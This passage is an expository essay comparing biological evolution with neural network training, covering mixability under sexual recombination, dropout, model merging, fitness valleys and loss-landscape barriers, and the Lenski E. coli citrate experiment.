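Selection for good mutants favours genotypes that survive small random changes. Sexual reproduction makes a much larger change every generation, because recombination gives each child a random half of each parent's genes. An allele that works only with particular other alleles is soon separated from them, whereas in an asexual lineage they can stay together for thousands of generations. In 2008 Adi Livnat, Christos Papadimitriou, Jonathan Dushoff and Marcus Feldman proposed that sex therefore shifts natural selection from favouring the best combinations of alleles to favouring alleles that do well in many combinations, a quality they called mixability.

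If the mixability theory is right, the genomes of sexual species consist largely of parts that work in many different combinations. A single run of gradient descent never exchanges parts with another network, so the theory would not be a reason to expect such parts in a trained network.

### A specialist and a good mixer

Suppose that one gene has the alleles a1 and a2, another has b1, b2 and b3, and the six combinations have these fitnesses:

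| | b1 | b2 | b3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1.3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.97 |
| a2 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |

*The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution* (Vasylenko, Feldman and Livnat, 2020) defines an allele's mixability as the average fitness of all genotypes that contain it, weighting rare and common genotypes equally. By this definition, a2 has the higher mixability.

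Suppose all six genotypes start equally common. Without recombination, each genotype grows according to its own fitness, so a1b1 takes over. With recombination, the growth of a1 depends on which b alleles it is paired with. If a share $y$ of the population carries b1 and the alleles pair at random, the average fitness of a1 is $0.8+0.5y$, which starts at 0.97, below the 1.05 of a2. But b1 has a higher average fitness than b2 and b3 as long as any a1 is present, so $y$ rises, and a1 overtakes a2 once more than half the population carries b1.

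| Generation | a1 without recombination | a1 with complete shuffling | b1 with complete shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 48% | 48% | 39% |
| 4 | 50% | 46% | 55% |
| 8 | 66% | 52% | 75% |
| 12 | 81% | 65% | 90% |

The first generation is the same in both populations because the alleles start out evenly mixed. After that, clones keep a1 and b1 together, while recombination separates them, slowing the spread of a1. a1b1 eventually takes over both populations, so the good mixer's advantage is temporary. Vasylenko and colleagues also note that the difference between sexual and asexual populations is clearest during this transition.

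A temporary advantage can still decide the outcome. If a1 starts at only 3 percent, a1b1 still takes over a large asexual population. With complete shuffling, a1 dies out before b1 reaches 40 percent, and the population stays at a fitness of 1.05 instead of reaching 1.3.

With other fitness values, good mixers can win more easily. The Simons Foundation (2010) illustrated simulations by Livnat's group in which an especially fit pair of alleles came to dominate an asexual population, while in a sexual population two good mixers replaced that pair. The general case is hard to analyse, and *An analytical contrast between fitness maximization and selection for mixability* (Livnat, Papadimitriou and Feldman) derives the effect mathematically for only one simple case.

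Recombination also lets selection favor an allele with higher mixability when only a small sample of the possible gene combinations has appeared. Vasylenko and colleagues simulated 2,000 individuals with 16 genes of two alleles each, which allows 65,536 genotypes. Fitness values were random, except that one allele of a chosen gene had slightly higher mixability than the other. With genetic drift removed, an allele with a 1.1 percent advantage in mixability spread more than the other allele in 59 percent of trials, although only 3 percent of the possible genotypes had appeared in the population. With an advantage of 8 percent or more, the allele with higher mixability spread more in at least 98 percent of trials.

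Adding genes did not make these judgements less accurate, much as an opinion poll of 2,000 people is about as accurate in a large country as in a small one. The simulations covered a single generation without mutation, so they don't show how well an allele will work with others that do not exist yet.

### Genes as players in a game

Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2012), in *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution*, connected mixability to a known learning algorithm, multiplicative weights. The algorithm keeps a weight for each of several options and, in every round, multiplies it by a factor that grows with the option's payoff. In their account each gene is a player, its alleles are the options, and all the genes receive the same payoff. If every fitness lies between $1-s$ and $1+s$, we can write it as $w_{ij}=1+s\Delta_{ij}$. The frequency $x_i$ of an allele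 then changes to

$$x_i'=x_i\,\frac{1+s\sum_j y_j\Delta_{ij}}{1+s\bar\Delta},$$

where $y_j$ is the frequency of partner $j$ and $\bar\Delta$ is the population average of $\Delta_{ij}$. For a1 in the example, $s$ is 0.3 and the sum starts at −1/9, so the numerator is 0.97, as before.

An allele's average fitness over its partners is also the derivative of the population's mean fitness with respect to that allele's frequency. Selection therefore changes the allele frequencies of each gene along the gradient of mean fitness, as if those of the other genes were fixed. Recombination brings evolution closer to gradient descent, which updates each weight using the derivative of the loss with the other weights held fixed.

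Chastain and colleagues assumed an infinite population, very weak selection and genes that vary independently. Meir and Parkes (2015), in *On Sex, Evolution, and the Multiplicative Weights Update Algorithm*, showed that the last assumption fails after one generation. Selection makes alleles that work well together occur together more often, and ordinary recombination removes only part of this association. In the example, a1b1 makes up 20.1 percent of the population after one generation of selection and free recombination, rather than the 18.6 percent expected if the alleles were independent.

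Chastain and colleagues relied on a theorem that such associations stay small under weak selection. But the theorem also requires selection to be weak compared with the recombination rate, and even small errors can add up until evolution and the algorithm reach different outcomes. Meir and Parkes corrected the result by using each allele's average fitness across the partners it actually occurs with, which takes the associations into account. Their version holds for any strength of selection and any recombination rate.

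They also objected to reading the result as a guarantee of high fitness. Multiplicative weights guarantees low regret, meaning that in the long run no single option would have done much better than the player's actual choices. Any population at an equilibrium already has this property, even if the equilibrium is the worst local maximum of fitness. In the population that lost a1, for example, the first gene has no regret because a1 would do worse than a2 with the partners now available, yet the population has missed the fittest genotype.

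### Robust gene networks

Recombination can also change how genes interact. In 2006 Ricardo Azevedo and colleagues compared sexual and asexual populations of simulated gene networks, using a model like the one in which Siegal and Bergman had found canalization. Each child inherits a gene together with all the connections that regulate it, so the gene must work in networks whose other parts come from another parent.

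*Recombination and mutational robustness in neutral fitness landscapes* (Klug, Park and Krug, 2019) summarises the 2006 findings. Sexual populations evolved networks that lost less fitness when recombination mixed them, and this also made the networks more robust to mutation. A by-product was negative epistasis, in which harmful mutations do more damage together than their separate effects would predict.

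Klug and colleagues explain the link between recombination and robustness with a model of two genes, each with the forms 0 and 1. The genotype 11 dies, and the other three are equally fit. The most robust genotype is 00, since both of its single mutants survive, while 01 and 10 each have one lethal mutant. When 01 mates with 10, the new combinations are 00 and 11, and only 00 survives. Recombination therefore keeps turning fragile genotypes into robust ones. If one in a thousand copies of each gene mutates per generation, Klug and colleagues' equations give 00 about 41 percent of the survivors without recombination and 92 percent with free recombination. They found the same tendency in larger and more irregular fitness landscapes.

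*An Evolving Genetic Architecture Interacts with Hill–Robertson Interference* (Whitlock, Peck, Azevedo et al., 2016) tested networks of 100 genes in populations of 10 to 10,000. During the first ten generations, the larger sexual populations lost fitness faster than asexual ones because recombination broke up combinations that worked. After 10,000 generations, sexual populations were fitter than asexual ones at every size except 10. In large populations, this was mainly because fewer of the sexual populations' mutations were harmful. Negative epistasis also evolved but did not explain the advantage.

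The advantage disappeared when Whitlock and colleagues lowered the mutation rate from 1 to 0.1 per genome per generation, or when the networks had very few connections. In another model, of the genes that divide a fly embryo into segments, recombination had little effect on robustness when individuals had one copy of each gene. *Effects of Ploidy and Recombination on Evolution of Robustness* suggests that the simulations may have been too short or the populations too small to show a larger effect.

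### Dropout

Without recombination, the units of a trained network can come to depend on one another in very specific ways. One unit may make a large error that another cancels, and nothing in gradient descent pushes them apart if their sum is right. *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014) describes a method that discourages this, and cites the 2008 group's theory of sex as a motivation.

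For each training example, dropout removes a random selection of units, typically half of the hidden ones, and updates only the weights of those that remain. A network with $n$ units contains $2^n$ possible smaller networks that share weights. After training, dropout restores every unit and scales down the outgoing weights to keep the expected output the same as during training.

A short calculation shows which arrangements dropout favours. Let an output be the sum of contributions $c_j$ from the hidden units, and let each unit remain with probability $p$. The expected squared error for a target $t$ is

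$$\Big(t-p\sum_j c_j\Big)^2+p(1-p)\sum_j c_j^2.$$

With $t=1$ and $p=½$, the first term is zero whenever the contributions sum to 2. The second term is 61 for contributions of 12 and −10, 1 for contributions of 2 and 0, and 0.5 for two contributions of 1. Dropout therefore penalises large contributions that cancel and favours dividing the output among several units.

Srivastava and colleagues found that dropout reduced the error on handwritten digits from 1.60 percent for a standard network to 1.35 percent, and to 0.95 percent with further changes. The final network had more than 65 million weights and was trained on only 60,000 images, so it could easily have memorised them.

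Still, dropout resembles sex only loosely. Recombination replaces an allele with another version of the same gene from another individual, whereas dropout deletes a unit and involves no second network. We should therefore expect dropout to make a network tolerate missing parts more than it makes those parts usable in other networks. Dropout's success also doesn't support the biological theory, because noise that breaks up fragile arrangements could improve a network whatever the reason for sex in nature.

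Most large language models are now trained without dropout. *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining* (Liu, Bauer and Manning, 2025) traces the decline from a rate of 0.5 in 2012 to 0.1 in BERT, GPT-2 and T5, and to no reported use in LLaMA. Newer models usually see each piece of training text only once, so they have little chance to memorise it. Liu and colleagues trained models with up to 1.4 billion weights this way, and those without dropout did better on every measure of ability.

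In Liu and colleagues' models, one of two methods for editing stored facts worked better without dropout, and the other worked equally well with or without it. They suspect that dropout leads a network to store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit has to change all of them. Srivastava and colleagues, however, had argued that mere copying would be a poor defence against dropout. The editing result is only indirect evidence of copying, since nobody counted the copies.

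A variant of dropout that skips whole layers at random is attracting new interest. *Don't Drop Dropout* (2026) reports that the average rate of skipping in training predicts how well a language model tolerates having layers skipped later to save computation. This is the same kind of disturbance the model was trained with.

### Crossing two networks

Engineers could introduce recombination directly by building a new network from the weights of two trained ones. This usually fails, because separately trained networks can have the same units in different orders. Suppose one network detects an object on the left with its first hidden unit and an object on the right with its second, and another network does the reverse. A child that takes its first unit from one parent and its second from the other has two detectors for one side and none for the other.

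A layer of $n$ units has $n!$ equivalent orderings. Suppose two large parent networks contain the same units in unrelated orders, and their child takes the unit at each position from a randomly chosen parent. On average, the child lacks a quarter of the units and has two copies of another quarter.

Biological populations avoid this problem because their members inherit a common gene order from recent ancestors. NEAT, the algorithm behind Picbreeder, imitates this by giving each new connection a number that its descendants keep. When two networks mate, the program lines up connections with the same number and takes each from a random parent. If only one parent has a connection, the child gets it only when that parent is fitter.

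In 2002 NEAT's inventors, Kenneth Stanley and Risto Miikkulainen, tested it on balancing two poles on a moving cart. Without crossover, NEAT still solved the task every time but needed about 1.5 times as many trials. Starting with full-sized networks instead of letting them grow hurt performance far more, so crossover helped but was not the main reason for NEAT's success.

Networks from gradient descent have no such labels, so the program has to find the matching units afterwards. In 2022 Samuel Ainsworth, Jonathan Hayase and Siddhartha Srinivasa did this by reordering one network to resemble the other. For networks A and B with one hidden layer, one of their methods looks for the reordering $P$ that maximises

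$$\langle W_1^A,\,PW_1^B\rangle+\langle W_2^A,\,W_2^BP^{\mathsf T}\rangle.$$

Here $W_1$ holds the weights into the hidden units and $W_2$ the weights out of them. The brackets denote the sum of the products of corresponding weights. After such matching, averaging the weights of some separately trained image classifiers caused almost no loss of performance, provided the layers were wide enough.

Reordering cannot help if the networks solve the task in different ways. For example, Shen and colleagues obtained both feedback and feedforward loops from gradient descent, and no reordering turns one into the other. Even in the two-weight network that has to output $4x$, taking one weight from the solution $(2, 2)$ and the other from $(-2, -2)$ gives $-4x$.

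### Model merging

Most successful merging avoids these difficulties by combining models that share a common ancestor. In 2022 Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues fine-tuned one image model many times with different settings and averaged the weights of the resulting models. The averaged model often outperformed the best individual one and took no more compute to run.

Small changes from a shared starting point combine well because they hardly interact. If two fine-tuning runs change the weights $w$ by $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, then to second order

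$$f(w+\delta_1+\delta_2)\approx f(w+\delta_1)+f(w+\delta_2)-f(w)+\delta_1^{\mathsf T}H\delta_2,$$

where $f$ is the network's output and $H$ its matrix of second derivatives. The last term is the epistasis between the changes. In the two-weight network, raising each weight from 2 to 2.1 gives an epistasis of 0.01, while moving each from 2 to −2 gives 16. The two versions of Qwen from Hoy and colleagues could likewise mix without harm, having started from the same model.

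Merging usually doesn't shape the parts of the models it combines, because engineers typically merge once, after gradient descent has formed each model. Recombination, in contrast, affects which alleles survive because the mixed offspring become parents in every generation. In 2024 Takuya Akiba and colleagues used evolution to find good ways of mixing existing models, and combined a Japanese language model with mathematical ones. Selection acted on how to mix the models, which ordinary training had produced.

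In 2025, João Abrantes, Robert Lange and Yujin Tang evolved small digit classifiers from random weights by repeatedly merging and selecting networks. A group of weights could last only if it worked in new combinations, so the search could favour mixability. The results showed that such a search can produce accurate classifiers, but they did not show whether the parts became more interchangeable than those of ordinary networks.

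Merging can also be part of gradient training. In federated averaging, which Brendan McMahan and colleagues introduced in 2017, copies of a model train separately on different data, a server averages their weights, and every copy starts the next round from the average. McMahan and colleagues found that averaging two digit classifiers worked badly if they had started from different random weights and well if they had started from the same ones.

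Repeated averaging should somewhat disfavor weight changes that help only alongside the other changes in one copy, because they may be useless in the average. The strength of this effect depends on how long the copies train apart. Averaging after every step of plain SGD is the same as training one model on a larger minibatch, so the effect disappears. If the copies train apart for too long, averaging them may no longer produce a working model.

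Researchers could test whether exchange shapes structure between these extremes by training a group of networks from one starting point and regularly replacing random units in each with the corresponding units from another. A second group would train equally long without exchanges. If swapping units after training did much less harm in the first group, recombination would have made the parts more interchangeable.

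## Fitness valleys in antibiotic resistance and the loss landscapes of networks

Recombination can keep a sexual population from reaching a fit combination of alleles by breaking the combination up. An asexual population can also miss such a combination if each mutation it requires is harmful alone and selection removes the first before the second arrives. Biologists call this a fitness valley between the population and the better genotype, and they often use such valleys to explain clumsy features of organisms. The vertebrate eye, for example, has a blind spot because its nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole in it. Any small change to this layout would probably have made vision worse. Whether similar explanations hold for trained networks depends on how often valleys block evolution and gradient descent.

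### Five mutations in a resistance gene

The effect of a mutation often depends on which other mutations are present, which is called epistasis. In sign epistasis, a mutation that helps alongside some mutations does harm alongside others. Weinreich, Delaney and colleagues (2006), in *Darwinian Evolution Can Follow Only Very Few Mutational Paths to Fitter Proteins*, studied a gene for beta-lactamase, an enzyme with which bacteria destroy penicillin and related antibiotics. Five mutations together raise resistance to one of these drugs, cefotaxime, tens of thousands of times. They built all 32 combinations and measured each one. These are eight of them, with resistance relative to the starting gene:

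| Other mutations | Without G238S | With G238S |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 16 |
| A42G | 1 | 260 |
| M182T | 0.7 | 360 |
| A42G and M182T | 16 | 4,100 |

Without G238S, neither A42G nor M182T helps alone (the measured drop to 0.7 is not statistically significant), but the two together raise resistance 16-fold. With G238S present, each helps on its own. This is partly because G238S makes the enzyme better at breaking down cefotaxime but less stable. M182T restores the stability, which matters less in the original enzyme because it is more stable to begin with.

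The five mutations can occur in 120 orders, but resistance rises at every step in only 18 of them. If all beneficial mutations were equally likely to spread, half of all populations would follow just four of these orders. If mutations with larger benefits were more likely to spread, half would follow just two. Weinreich and colleagues concluded that protein evolution may be largely repeatable.

No population would get stuck on this map, however. From every combination except the best, at least one single change raises resistance, so there is only one peak. A trap needs reciprocal sign epistasis, in which each of two mutations is harmful without the other and helpful with it:

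| Fitness | b | B |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0.993 |
| A | 0.993 | 1.1 |

If these were the only two genes, a population at ab would be on a local peak, with a valley between it and AB. Leaving neutral mutations aside, every landscape with several peaks contains such a pair of mutations. But according to *Evolution as fitness landscape navigation*, a review by Srivastava, Bank and colleagues (2026), a landscape with enough genes can have a single peak even though almost every pair of mutations has the pattern in this table, because other mutations provide a way up.

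### How populations cross a valley

Weissman, Desai and colleagues (2009), in *The rate at which asexual populations cross fitness valleys*, calculated how long a crossing takes. Let the first mutation occur at rate $\mu_0$ and cost $\delta$ in fitness, and let the second occur at rate $\mu_1$ and bring the total advantage to $s$. In a small population of $N$ individuals, the harmful mutation can spread to everyone by genetic drift, and the second mutation follows later. A given single mutant spreads in this way with probability

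$$\rho=\frac{e^{\delta}-1}{e^{N\delta}-1},$$

which becomes negligible once $N$ is much larger than $1/\delta$.

Large populations cross by stochastic tunnelling, in which the second mutation arises while the first is still rare. A lineage of single mutants has a probability of about $\delta$ of growing to about $1/\delta$ individuals, and selection then removes it within about another $1/\delta$ generations. Such a lineage provides about $1/\delta^2$ opportunities for the second mutation. Each opportunity succeeds with probability $\mu_1 s$, since a beneficial mutant escapes chance loss with a probability of about $s$. Each single mutant therefore leads to success with probability $\mu_1s/\delta$, and the expected wait is

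$$\tau\approx\frac{\delta}{N\mu_0\mu_1 s}.$$

With $\delta=0.007$, $s=0.1$, $\mu_0=10^{-5}$, $\mu_1=10^{-6}$ and 10,000 individuals, the wait is about 700,000 generations. It would be about 32,000 if the first mutation were neutral, and only about 100 if a single mutation at rate $\mu_0$ brought the whole advantage. The formulas give these waits for other population sizes:

| Population | Generations to cross | Main route |
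|---|---|---|
| 100 | 240,000 | Drift |
| 1,000 | about 5 million | Both |
| 10,000 | 700,000 | Tunnelling |
| 1,000,000 | 7,000 | Tunnelling |

The population of 1,000 waits longest because it is too large to cross the valley by drift and too small to cross it by tunnelling. Whether evolution is stuck therefore depends on population size as well as on the landscape. If the intermediate steps are neutral and the population is large, the valley's width matters less than one might expect. Requiring a third mutation, also at a rate of $10^{-6}$, makes success only about 18 times less likely.

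### Larger maps

Crossing a valley takes far longer if each mutation must change one particular letter of DNA. *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape* (Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues, 2023) uses a mutation rate of $2.2\times10^{-10}$ per letter for *E. coli*. At that rate, even a population of 100 million would need about 14 billion generations to cross the valley in the example. For such mutations, adaptation depends on finding a path that avoids valleys.

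Papkou and colleagues looked for ways around fitness valleys by editing nine letters in the gene for the enzyme that the antibiotic trimethoprim attacks. They measured how well bacteria with nearly all 262,144 possible versions of the gene grew in the drug. About 93 percent of the versions did not work. The landscape had 514 peaks, about as many as expected if fitness were assigned at random, and 408 of them were less fit than the original gene.

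They then simulated a million populations that started from random variants and acquired one mutation at a time. Despite the many poor peaks, 76.5 percent of the populations reached one of the 74 high peaks. Populations could reach the typical poor peak from only 28 variants, but the typical high peak from 69 percent of all variants.

Five mutations from a high peak, resistance evolution in this map looks about as constrained as in the beta-lactamase gene. Fitness rises at every step along 21 percent of the shortest paths, compared with 15 percent (18 of 120) for beta-lactamase. But five mutations can occur in 120 orders, so about 25 paths are open, and a population needs only one. At nine mutations the share falls to 1 percent, but there can be more than 360,000 orders, so many paths can still be open. Longer detours through extra mutations played no major role.

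Much of this ease may come from a single position in the enzyme. Almost all working variants have one of two similar amino acids there, and 78 percent of the successful populations began by acquiring one of them. The map also covers only a tiny part of one gene, but other recent maps resemble it. *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape of the bacterial transcription factor* TetR reports 2,092 peaks among 17,765 versions of a stretch of DNA that a regulatory protein binds.

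### Why many dimensions help

*Dynamic Landscapes* (2012) credits the geneticist Ronald Fisher with observing that peaks become saddle points in many dimensions, meaning they are highest in some directions but not in others. A genotype is a peak only if no mutation improves it. If fitness were random, a genotype with $D$ possible mutations would be a peak with probability $1/(D+1)$. Nine DNA letters allow 27 single-letter changes, while the whole *E. coli* genome allows about 14 million. A mutation elsewhere in the genome may therefore improve a genotype that is a peak on a small map, just as G238S provided a way past the flat ground between A42G and M182T.

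Sergey Gavrilets developed a related idea, in which fit genotypes form ridges around "holes" of low fitness. In the simplest model, each genotype is viable with probability $p$. With $L$ genes of two forms each, a viable genotype has $pL$ viable neighbours on average. Once this number exceeds about 1, a connected cluster of viable genotypes extends through the whole space. With 1,000 genes, this requires only slightly more than one genotype in 1,000 to be viable. In *A dynamical theory of speciation on holey adaptive landscapes*, Gavrilets expected evolution along such a cluster to proceed by weakly selected mutations.

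In a similar model with $n$ continuous traits, the threshold falls much faster, as $1/2^n$, according to *Percolation on fitness landscapes*. For 20 traits, that is about one in a million instead of one in 20. A network's weights are also continuous, so good weight settings may connect even more easily than good genotypes do. But random viability is a crude assumption for both genotypes and networks, and the same paper reports that correlations between neighbours can help or hinder connection.

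Large neutral sets can also open routes, because each neutral mutation changes which phenotypes are one step away. In *The structure of genotype-phenotype maps makes fitness landscapes navigable*, Greenbury, Louis and Ahnert (2022) studied models of RNA folding, protein folding and protein complexes. They found that populations could reach the fittest phenotype from almost any other without crossing a valley, even when each phenotype's fitness was random. This navigability depends on the chemistry, though. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* (2026) compares RNA's real pairing rules with invented ones. Only three of the ten sets of rules, including the real one, allowed more than 80 percent of simulated populations to reach the highest fitness.

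### Minima and saddle points

In a loss landscape, local minima correspond to fitness peaks, and barriers of high loss correspond to fitness valleys. Gradient descent has no equivalent of tunnelling, because it moves a single network down the slope. Large steps or minibatch noise may carry the network over a low barrier, but a high and wide barrier would be harder for it to cross than for a large population. Researchers long expected bad local minima to be a serious problem for neural networks.

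Local minima with high loss turned out to be much rarer than expected, for a reason similar to Fisher's. A point where the gradient is zero is a minimum only if the loss doesn't curve down in any direction. If the loss were equally likely to curve up or down in each of 100 directions, independently of the others, about one such point in $10^{30}$ would be a minimum. Real curvatures don't follow these odds, and at low loss most of them are upward. Physicists had found that in many random landscapes, nearly all the zero-gradient points with high loss are saddles, while the minima lie close to the lowest loss. In 2014 Yann Dauphin and colleagues found the same pattern in small trained networks.

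The two-weight network trained to output $4x$ has a saddle at $(0,0)$, where the loss $\tfrac12(w_1w_2-4)^2$ has zero gradient, curvature −4 along $(1,1)$ and curvature +4 along $(1,-1)$. Gradient descent converges to this saddle only from starting points exactly on the line $w_2=-w_1$. From any other point near the saddle, it moves away slowly at first. With a learning rate of 0.01, each step multiplies the displacement along $(1,1)$ by 1.04, so growing from 0.0001 to about 1 takes more than 200 steps. Because a saddle can delay training in this way without stopping it permanently, a loss curve that has stopped falling is weak evidence of a local minimum.

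### Paths between separately trained networks

Good solutions could still be isolated from one another. In 2018, groups led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler tested this on image classifiers trained from different random weights. On the straight line between two such networks, the loss rose steeply. Garipov's group then allowed the path to bend at one point and trained the position of the bend to lower the average loss along the path. The loss stayed low all the way. The existence of such a path is called mode connectivity, and it is linear if the path is straight. The barrier on a straight path between weights $w_A$ and $w_B$ is

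$$\max_{0\le t\le1}\Big[L\big((1-t)w_A+tw_B\big)-(1-t)L(w_A)-tL(w_B)\Big].$$

The two-weight network shows how additional units remove a barrier. Its solutions $(2,2)$ and $(-2,-2)$ lie on separate curves, and any path between them must pass through a point where one weight is zero and the loss is 8. Now add a second hidden unit, so that the output is $(u_1v_1+u_2v_2)\,x$, and follow

$$u_1=v_1=2\cos\theta,\qquad u_2=v_2=2\sin\theta$$

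from $\theta=0$ to $\theta=\pi$. The sum of the products is always 4, so the loss is zero throughout. The second unit takes over the work while the first changes sign, and then hands it back.

A mutating population would drift along this path, but gradient descent would never follow it because the gradient is zero all along it. Mode connectivity means that no loss barrier has to separate the solutions, but it doesn't imply that training moves between them. This also fits Skriloff's proposed explanation for why the size of the neutral set had almost no effect in networks trained on alternating tasks.

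Proteins show a similar difference between a naive path and a carefully chosen one. *High fitness paths can connect proteins with low sequence overlap* describes a search for routes between two beta-lactamases that differ at 163 positions. When the changes were made in random order, a model trained on protein sequences rated the intermediate proteins as implausible. A guided search found routes where the intermediates' ratings stayed between those of the two original proteins. These ratings are only predictions, and real fitness may dip where they do not.

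Some straight-line barriers exist only because the two networks have their units in different orders, a problem that also occurs in crossover. With two hidden units, the solutions $(2,2,0,0)$ and $(0,0,2,2)$ compute the same function, but the loss halfway between them is 2. In 2021 Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most wide networks trained by SGD on the same task would have no barrier between them once their units were reordered. Ainsworth and colleagues found support for this in wide image classifiers, but barriers remained between narrower ones.

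Transformers have further symmetries, such as rotations of some internal representations. In 2025 Alexander Theus and colleagues included these in the matching and found straight paths with little or no barrier between separately trained image transformers and between small language models.

### Barriers that remain

Small networks can still get trapped. In 2018 Itay Safran and Ohad Shamir trained networks with one hidden layer to imitate another network of the same size. They proved that bad local minima exist for networks with 6 to 20 hidden units, and gradient descent often ended in them. Adding one or two units made this much less common.

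Barriers also remain between networks that solve a task in different ways. In 2022 Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues fine-tuned one language model many times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models scored about equally on ordinary test questions but formed groups separated by barriers. One group relied mostly on words the sentences shared, while another made more use of word order. Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues found similar barriers between image classifiers that relied on different cues. There may therefore be no straight path of low loss from a network that has learned a shortcut to one that uses the better method, though a curved path may exist.

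Gradient descent can also get stuck in flat regions of the loss landscape that mutation could escape. A ReLU unit whose total input is negative for every training example outputs zero, and its incoming weights get no gradient. Ordinary training can't reactivate the unit unless changes in earlier layers alter its input, but a large enough mutation can.

### A barrier for one search only

*Multi-Behavioral Evolved Substrates Through Neuromodulation and Activation Selection* (Claret, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the opposite case, in which mutation gets stuck but gradient descent does not. A network with ten hidden units had to learn five logical operations, including XOR, with one set of weights. A separate signal for each task adjusted the sensitivity of the hidden units. In every generation, the evolutionary search kept the best networks among parents and offspring.

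| Method | Runs that solved all five tasks |
|---|---|
| Adam, learning rate 0.01 | 100% |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 90% |
| Evolutionary search | 76.7% |
| Evolutionary search, two hidden layers | 100% |

Each figure comes from 30 runs. In all seven failures of the search with one layer, the network got exactly three of the four XOR cases right. Adam found a solution every time at the higher learning rate, so the network could represent one, and the failures were due to the search.

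The difference between 100 and 76.7 percent narrowly missed significance, with a *p*-value of 0.011 against the threshold of 0.01 that Claret and colleagues had set. But with three inputs per operation instead of two, Adam still succeeded in every run, while the evolutionary search succeeded in only 26.7 percent. Larger populations raised that rate to 50 percent, but further increases in size did not help.

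The two methods may not have faced the same landscape, though. In the main experiments, Claret and colleagues defined fitness as the product of the accuracies on the five tasks. Accuracy on XOR changes only when an answer flips, so a mutation that brings the fourth answer closer to correct without flipping it does not raise fitness. Adam needs a smooth loss, which falls as the answer gets closer. Researchers could test whether this difference matters by giving the evolutionary search the same smooth loss. If it then succeeded in every run, the barrier would come from the scoring rather than from mutation.

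### Traps and predictability

Evolution getting stuck with a design is therefore a poor reason to expect the same design in a trained network. Evolution may get stuck because mutations are rare, because a population has an unfavourable size, or because no single mutation helps. Gradient descent changes every weight at once and is usually applied to networks wide enough to have few places to get stuck. The argument is stronger for small networks and for networks that have already settled on one of several quite different mechanisms.

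A poor structure can also survive in a trained network without any barrier around it. The gradient-trained skull network already produced the right picture, so a more orderly arrangement would no longer have lowered its loss. Researchers could test whether a barrier or a lack of pressure is responsible by adding a small reward for the better structure. If ordinary training then reaches that structure from the existing weights while the loss stays low, no barrier was blocking it.

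Easier movement across a landscape tends to make final performance more predictable and final structure less predictable. Papkou and colleagues ran 1,000 simulated populations from each of 1,000 starting variants. Populations from the same variant reached about 30 different high peaks on average, with about 36 percent of them ending at the most common peak. Most populations became highly resistant, but which genotype they ended with depended on chance.

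However, the number of open paths is a poor measure of this unpredictability, because an open path can be so unlikely that it hardly affects the outcome. In *Probing Evolutionary Repeatability*, Roy (2009) reanalysed the beta-lactamase data and found that allowing neutral steps raised the number of open paths about 23-fold but changed the repeatability of evolution much less.

In gradient descent, the starting weights and the optimiser largely determine which of the accessible solutions training reaches. The two-weight network has infinitely many perfect solutions on each of its two curves, with no barrier along either, yet gradient descent from small random weights nearly always ends with two weights of almost equal size. Where barriers are rare, predictions about internal structure must rely more on such biases in training than on the barriers.

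## Citrate-eating bacteria and repeated training runs: how much depends on history

Even where no barriers separate good solutions, runs of the same process can end with different structures because chance events early in a run affect what happens later. A process is path dependent if its final structure depends on the order of earlier events, even when the task and final performance are the same. Researchers can measure path dependence by repeating the process many times from the same start. Biologists have done this with one set of bacteria since 1988, and engineers do it whenever they repeat a training run with a new random seed.

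### Twelve populations from one strain

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski founded twelve populations of *E. coli* from a single strain. Every day his laboratory moves 1 percent of each population to a fresh flask with a little glucose, where the bacteria double six or seven times. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes a sample of each population, which it can later revive. The bacteria do not exchange genes, so the populations can diverge only through mutation, selection and drift.

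The twelve populations have stayed alike in many ways. Over 50,000 generations, a typical population became about 70 percent fitter than its ancestor, while a typical pair of populations differed in fitness by only a few percent, according to *What is adaptation by natural selection*. Blount (2011), in *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population*, lists changes that all twelve share, such as larger cells, the loss of the ability to feed on the sugar ribose, and mutations in at least three of the same genes, though the exact mutation within a gene usually differs. The populations also differ more in conditions they did not evolve in. After 2,000 generations, their changes in fitness varied about a hundred times as much on maltose and lactose as on glucose.

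The flasks also contain citrate, at about 12 times the concentration of glucose, because the inventor of the growth medium added it to make penicillin kill bacteria more efficiently. *E. coli* can digest citrate but cannot bring it into the cell when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, one population evolved a way to do so. Citrate users made up 0.5 percent of that population at first, rose to 19 percent, fell to 1 percent, and then took over as they became better at using citrate, and the population grew several-fold. Minnich and Hovde (2025), in *Evolutionary poker lacks a full deck when modelling the LTEE Cit+ phenotype*, note that no other population has evolved this ability in another 20 years.

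### Replaying evolution from frozen bacteria

Citrate use could have evolved so late, and only once, because it required an extremely rare mutation. In that case, the chance of evolving it should have been the same at any time. If earlier mutations had made it more likely, later bacteria should have had a better chance than their ancestors. Blount, Borland and Lenski tested this in 2008 by reviving bacteria from many points in the population's past.

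In their first experiment, 72 new populations evolved for about 3,700 generations under the original conditions. In the other two, the researchers spread huge numbers of cells on plates where citrate was the only food, and waited 59 or 45 days for colonies. These are the numbers of populations or plates that produced citrate users:

| Generation of the revived bacteria | New populations | Plates, second experiment | Plates, third experiment |
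|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 15,000 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 800 |
| 20,000 to 30,000 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 150 | 4 of 1,200 |
| 30,500 to 32,500 | 4 of 30 | 5 of 150 | 4 of 800 |

If every generation had been equally likely to succeed, results this skewed towards later generations would have had a probability of 0.0085 in the first experiment, 0.0007 in the second and 0.08 in the third. The third result is weak by itself, but the combined probability for all three is below 0.0001.

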